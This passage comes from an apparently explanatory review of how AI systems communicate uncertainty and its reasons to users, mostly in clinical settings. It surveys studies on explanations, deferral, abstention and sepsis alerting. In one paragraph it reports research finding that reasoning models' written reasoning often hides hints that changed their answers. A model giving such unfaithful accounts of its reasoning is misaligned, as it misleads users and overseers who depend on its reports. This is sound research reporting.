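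Such explanations have since become routine, because language models seldom answer without supporting detail. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these explanations affect users. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants took contradictions in an explanation as a sign that something was wrong and looked for sources to check the details.

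The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with access to responses from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine based on language models. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

| What came with the answer | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers |
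|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Rose | Rose |
| Links to sources | Rose, but less than with an explanation | Fell |
| An explanation that contradicted itself | Not the focus of the comparison | Lower than with a consistent explanation or none |

Explanations and sources both made people more confident in their own final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. The second effect would be a serious drawback if stated reasons had it too, since much of their value lies in prompting users to get more information.

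The contradictions are the closest thing in this experiment to a reason for doubt, though an unintended one. They showed readers that something was wrong with a particular answer, and people relied less on wrong answers when contradictions were present. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on explanations and sources, because the contradictions arose naturally in the responses and were not randomly assigned. People may already be more suspicious on the questions that produce contradictory explanations.

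A reason for uncertainty may not persuade people in the same way as a justification. "The blood test is missing" is a reason not to rely on the 30%, while "age and family history raise the estimate" is a reason to rely on it. But if giving any reason made people more likely to accept a recommendation, stating reasons for doubt would raise acceptance of the system's least certain outputs, where it would help least. The calculation for the wine experiment showed that following a system more closely gains little when the system is right only slightly more than half the time.

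### When the reason is false

A false reason can do more harm than an uninformative one because people may act on it. For example, the 19-year-old from the first section also has no cholesterol value on record. The system estimates a 30% chance of disease. Its confidence ought to be low because its training data included hardly any patients of this age, but the software only checks for empty fields, so the screen reads "Uncertain because cholesterol is missing".

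Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 48% of young patients with this estimate are ill. The losses are again 2 for leaving a sick patient untreated, 1 for treating a healthy one, and 0.1 for a test. Suppose also that referral to a specialist who knows the true risk in young patients has a loss of 0.1.

| What the screen says | What the clinician does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only "30%" | Does not treat | 0.96 |
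| Cholesterol is missing | Orders the test, still sees about 30%, does not treat | 1.06 |
| Few patients of this age in the training data | Refers the patient, who gets treatment | 0.62 |

The false reason leads the clinician to order a useless test and, worse, gives her false assurance. Once the cholesterol result is in the record, the warning disappears. She has done what the message implied she should do, and the estimate has barely changed, so she now has more reason to trust it than if she had never seen a warning.

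Developers can test whether a missing value causes the uncertainty by filling in each plausible result and running the system again. If the estimate barely changes, as with cholesterol here, the missing value is not the cause. Detecting an unfamiliar case requires a different tool, such as the reliability score in the skin-lesion study, which compares how a network processes an image with how it processed similar training images. One image in that study had a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11, so users who saw only the melanoma score would have had no sign of a problem.

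Language models pose a harder problem because they generate their reasons the same way they generate their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues point out that these explanations usually offer evidence for the answer and do not necessarily reflect how the model reached it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by planting hints in questions. When a hint had changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

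That experiment was about reasons for an answer. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) examined doubt, comparing how uncertain models sounded with how uncertain they were. The two largely failed to match, though prompts inspired by the way people monitor their own thinking improved the match. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both studies. Even a model that expresses the right amount of doubt could still give the wrong reason for it.

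Researchers could test whether a model's stated reason is the real cause of its low confidence by removing a key fact from a medical question, confirming that the model's confidence drops, and checking whether it cites the missing fact when asked why. They would also need to remove an unimportant fact and check that the model doesn't cite that too, because a model that cites every gap would pass the first test. Methods like CLUE, which draw on the model's internal workings, should be more likely to pass both tests than asking the model to explain itself.

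### Making the reason cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer a more hopeful account of why people accept explained answers too easily. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, they argue that people weigh effort against benefit when deciding whether to engage with an explanation. On this account, few people will use an explanation to check an answer if doing so is about as hard as solving the problem from scratch, but they will catch more of the system's mistakes if the explanation makes checking much easier.

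In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. How often they followed wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. When the maze was difficult, an explanation that made the answer easy to verify could reduce over-reliance.

A simple version of the argument is that checking is worthwhile when

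effort of checking < chance of an error × share of errors the check reveals × cost of an error

Suppose an error does 1 unit of harm and reading the explanation reveals half of all errors. Reading then prevents up to 0.20 units of expected harm when the answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, and up to 0.08 when the chance is 16%. If the effort of reading is equivalent to 0.10 units of harm, a sensible person reads the first explanation and skips the second. Similarly, participants in the drop-out study spent more time when the AI disagreed with them.

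Some explanations are easy to check, as with the trivia question that asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI teammate used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can see that the answer is element 7, nitrogen. The team had already answered nitrogen and kept that answer, although the wrong one had the higher confidence score.

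The experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also fits this account. Links to sources gave people a way to check an answer, and people relied less on wrong answers.

Some reasons for uncertainty are easier to check than others. A clinician can open the record and confirm in seconds that a blood test is missing, but she cannot confirm that its absence lowered the system's confidence unless the screen also shows the estimates for a positive and a negative result. It is even harder for her to check a claim that the training data contained few similar patients. Showing the number of such patients would help, though she would still have to take that number on trust.

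### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also use cognitive forcing, methods that try to make people think before the advice can sway them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three of these methods with ordinary explanations, including one that required people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's. According to the summary by Spillner and colleagues, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but participants liked them less. Some extra effort is necessary, because a design that is as easy as accepting the advice would not force anyone to think.

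Spillner and colleagues also describe a large study by Green and Chen (2019), in which people and AI performed better together when the people decided first. In another study, by Fogliato and colleagues (2022), people who decided first were less likely to agree with an AI that gave a recommendation and a confidence score, though they did not necessarily make better decisions.

People may not read the reason even if they decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. All 283 participants in the drop-out study answered before the suggestion appeared, yet nearly nine in ten of those who got the hidden instruction missed it. Having already answered may have made it easier to ignore the explanation when the AI agreed with them.

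In the trivia tournaments, when a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AI teammates gave the same wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. The most skilled teams were especially prone to this. Teams couldn't rely on the AI's confidence scores to correct the error, because when humans and AI disagreed, choosing by those scores was hardly better than chance.

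A clinician could make the same mistake. If she has already written "no disease" and the screen then shows an estimate of 30%, she may take it as confirmation and move on without reading that the blood test is missing. A system could reduce that risk by telling her about the missing test before she commits to an answer and showing the estimate only after she has answered.

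## Would abstaining or asking for the missing information work better?

A system could also abstain, which means declining to give a recommendation. In this case, it would show the clinician no estimate until someone runs the blood test. Engineers also call this selective prediction, or deferral when the system hands the decision to a person. Abstaining keeps the clinician from over-relying on the estimate, but she also loses any useful information it contains.

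| What the screen says | What the clinician gains | What she loses or risks |
|---|---|---|
| "30%, uncertain because the blood test is missing" | An estimate and a way to improve it | She may follow the 30% and skip the test |
| "No estimate" | Nothing to over-rely on | The estimate, and any hint about what to do next |
| "No estimate because the blood test is missing" | A hint about what to do next | The estimate, which would help her decide whether to order the test |
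| "Enter a blood test result to get an estimate" | A definite next step and a better estimate later | Time, and any help at all if the result can't arrive before she must decide |

The loss in the third row is easy to overlook. With the losses used earlier, the test is worth running for a patient at 30% but not for one at 3%. The message "No estimate because the blood test is missing" is the same for both patients, so the clinician can't tell which one to test. A system that requests the result could avoid this by first checking whether any result would change the best treatment.

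*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an intermediate approach by Ma and colleagues (2023), which estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right about a case. When the estimate favours the person, the system shows its explanation without the recommendation, or withholds the recommendation until the person has decided.

Clinicians may rarely see any of these designs. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), an interview study at a Belgian hospital, quotes a radiologist who complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

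### Telling people that the system deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested how people respond when an AI defers a case to them. The AI sorted photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti by whether they showed an animal. It deferred about 1% of the photographs, those with scores in the range where it was less reliable than people. The researchers showed 198 online participants 80 of these photographs, 20 with each of four messages.

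| What the message contained | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% |
| That the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | About 56% |
| Both | About 59% |

The last two figures are calculated from reported averages. People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between withholding a doubtful recommendation and showing it with a warning, and people did about three points better when it was withheld.

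The AI had deferred on all of the photographs, so the notice of deferral couldn't have helped people tell one from another. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder, though they didn't record how long anyone took. The phrase "I'm not sure, but" may have worked similarly in Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment.

The prediction did harm because people and the AI had difficulty with the same photographs. Without seeing the prediction, participants agreed with the AI on 70% of the photographs it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so wrong predictions could change more answers. Showing only the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong.

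Whether showing the AI's prediction helps or hurts depends on how often the AI is right. The researchers picked photographs so that it was right on exactly half, and showing its prediction on these reduced performance by an average of 1.8 points. Across all the photographs it deferred on in the test data, it was right 57.7% of the time. If the benefit of seeing a correct prediction and the harm of seeing a wrong one stayed the same size, the reduction there would be only 0.7 points, and showing the prediction would help if the AI were right more than about 63% of the time. A designer deciding whether to withhold a low-confidence recommendation therefore needs to know how low the confidence is and how well people do on the same cases.

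### When the system withholds part of its advice

Clinicians responded less well to deferral. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Acute respiratory failure has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), each treated differently, and a patient can have more than one at once.

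Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's score for every condition. In the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the scores that were likely to mislead. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, and deliberately included some correct ones, about 11% of the total, to imitate an imperfect system. These are the results for the conditions where the AI's score was likely to mislead:

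| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without having the condition | Had the condition but went untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The misleading score | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the score eliminated the extra needless treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a missed treatment may be the more harmful error in these patients. Engineers usually evaluate deferral by assuming that people decide deferred cases as they would without AI, and this experiment suggests that the assumption can be wrong.

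Perhaps clinicians took the message to mean that the AI had found nothing. The researchers had tried to prevent this by making everyone in the group confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The conditions with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

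If misreading is the cause, a stated reason might fix it. "No pneumonia score because the X-ray is unreadable" is hard to mistake for "no pneumonia". But no group saw a reason, so this is a guess. Clinicians also always did the cases without AI first and may have been more tired or less careful later, which could skew the comparison with unaided decisions. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random.

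### Effects on the cases where the system does answer

Abstaining on some cases can change how people treat an AI's advice on the others. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions. One AI advised on every decision, while the other told users it would advise selectively. The second AI abstained at random, so its advice was no better than the first's.

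People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the selective AI's advice, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' response to mental effort, since they must reconcile each recommendation with their own opinion, and abstention leaves them fewer to reconcile. An exploratory analysis suggests that the self-described experts also made more accurate decisions. However, the advice was always appropriate, so accepting more of it could only help, as in the wine experiment.

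The mix of cases a system hands over also matters. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, show that systems trained to defer may hand over disproportionately many cases from the rarer class. In their experiment with 226 people who classified deferred items, they found that this imbalance can make people's decisions worse. If a hospital's system deferred mostly on patients with a rare disease, for example, clinicians could come to misjudge how common the disease is.

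An AI that always answers discourages people from saying "I don't know." In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without access to AI advice declined to answer 36% of the time. With access, participants hardly ever declined, although they were still free to. Advice also nearly doubled their confidence. In the blood test case, the clinician's best choice may be to wait for the result, and a number on the screen could make her less likely to wait.

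### A sepsis model that labels cases "indeterminate"

Some hospital software already abstains. COMPOSER estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from routine data such as vital signs and laboratory results (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). Before giving a score, it compares the patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data don't resemble either group closely enough, it labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. This can happen because values are missing or were entered wrongly, or because the patient is unlike those in the training data.

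In records from two American health systems, COMPOSER labelled roughly 20% of its hourly assessments indeterminate for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. The developers credit this with cutting false alarms by 77% to 85% compared with simpler models. In a typical group, only about 1% of patients with sepsis went unassessed for the entire period when the software should have raised an alarm.

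But a nurse can't tell from the label "indeterminate" which of the possible causes applies. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat such a patient differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest splitting the label by how much data is missing and how high the risk score would have been, so that some cases could prompt staff to order more laboratory tests. Staff would then also have a reason why the model gave no prediction.

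Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. From December 2022, nurses who opened a high-risk patient's chart saw an alert with the main reasons for the risk. Over the next five months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% the researchers projected from earlier trends, a difference of about 22 deaths. Staff also followed the recommended steps of sepsis treatment in 53% of cases, compared with a projected 48%.

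This study measured outcomes for real patients, which none of the experiments on stated reasons did. However, it had no control group over the same months, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. It also evaluated the whole alert system and didn't report what staff did about indeterminate cases. An alert appeared only when the risk score passed a threshold, so a nurse could have seen no alert for a patient the software couldn't assess and wrongly assumed the patient was at low risk.

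### Looking for the information before answering

The missing information is sometimes already in the hospital's files. A later version of COMPOSER, described by Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, searches for it there before alerting anyone. When the risk score falls in an uncertain middle range, a language model reads the doctors' and nurses' notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. The system then raises an alarm only if sepsis is among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

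In a test on new emergency patients in May and June 2024, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 25% to 58%, while the system caught about 71% of sepsis cases, the same as before. The researchers measured the accuracy of the alarms, not whether patients got better treatment, but the result suggests that a system should check clinicians' notes for missing information before asking them for it.

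*Concordance of a decision algorithm and multidisciplinary team meetings* (Ng, Oehring and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned trial of a system that can both abstain and ask for missing information. The system supports meetings at a Berlin hospital where specialists choose treatments for liver cancer. It searches the patient's record for every item the specialists need. If it can't find one, it is meant to check whether it can still recommend a treatment or whether the patient needs more diagnostic tests first. It also records whether it searched for a missing item or never looked for it, a difference that an empty field would not show. The published plan contains no results, and the trial's main measure is how often the system agrees with the specialists. That measure would not show whether naming the missing item improved their decisions.

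### The CURE-AI proposal

CURE-AI, the 2026 framework by Zikos and colleagues, combines abstaining with giving a reason and requesting the missing information. Their example is a 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney disease who enters hospital mildly confused. The system calculates a high probability of hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar), but with high uncertainty. The patient's continuous glucose monitor hasn't synced, and the record has no metabolic panel (blood tests that include blood sugar and kidney function). The system abstains, names both gaps, and prompts the clinician to order an urgent panel and sync the monitor.

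The system's response then changes with the cause of the uncertainty. The panel shows that the patient's kidney function is declining, which means the usual insulin dose conflicts with the hospital's protocol, so the system proposes an adjusted one. It can't predict exactly how the patient's blood sugar will respond, but the record is now complete, so it advises the clinician to accept this uncertainty instead of ordering more tests. It also leaves the final dose to the clinician, because too much insulin could be dangerous.

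Zikos and colleagues are unclear about what the system withholds at first. They write that it abstains instead of giving a low-confidence prediction, but in their sample message it calls hyperglycaemia "probable" and pauses only the treatment recommendation. Pausing only the recommendation seems better, because it still protects the patient from a badly chosen insulin dose and leaves the clinician with an estimate that can help her judge how urgent the tests are.

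CURE-AI is a framework that no clinician has used, and the patient in its example is invented. Its developers propose a simulation on old hospital records, followed by a study with clinicians. They say they would have to revise the framework if clinicians who used it didn't order fewer inappropriate tests or break fewer protocols than clinicians with an ordinary system. A trial should also measure the delays caused by waiting for data, which are the main drawback of asking first.

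### Do language models ask?

A chatbot can ask for missing information, but studies from 2025 found that language models seldom did. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) found in conversation logs that models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should have declined to answer as posed, including some that left out necessary information. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at declining, on average.

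Models also have to ask the right question. In *QuestBench*, Li, Kim and Wang (2025) gave models problems that were each missing one fact. The best models usually identified the missing fact in simple mathematics problems, but did so only 40% to 50% of the time in logic and planning problems. A medical chatbot with the same weakness might ask about cholesterol when it needed the blood test.

The models in these three studies have since been replaced by newer ones, and none of the studies tested whether a clarifying question led people to better decisions. There is also little evidence on how users react. Wolczynski and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which people were frustrated when a chatbot refused requests on safety grounds. People may be more patient with a chatbot that tells them what it needs before it can answer.

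### What published rules ask for

AI developers' rules for their models mostly call for expressing uncertainty, not explaining it. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. The phrases it suggested, such as "I think" and "I'm not sure", give no reason. OpenAI addressed missing information separately, asking models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user.

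In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. A model could meet this demand for calibration without ever giving the reason for its low confidence.

The US Food and Drug Administration comes closer to asking for a reason. Its guidance on clinical decision support, issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026, explains when such software falls outside the rules for medical devices. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves. To help them do so, the 2022 text recommends that the software list relevant unknowns, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, which would cover the missing blood test. But the guidance isn't binding, and software could follow this recommendation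 by listing every empty field without indicating which one lowered its confidence.

The EU's AI Act deals mainly with a system's general limits. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Under Article 14, people overseeing these systems must be able to understand their limitations, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, and disregard their output. These duties were postponed in 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A provider could meet Article 13 with a standing notice that accuracy falls when laboratory results are missing. Neither article explicitly requires the system to show a clinician that a particular patient's result is missing, or why confidence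 in that patient's estimate is low.
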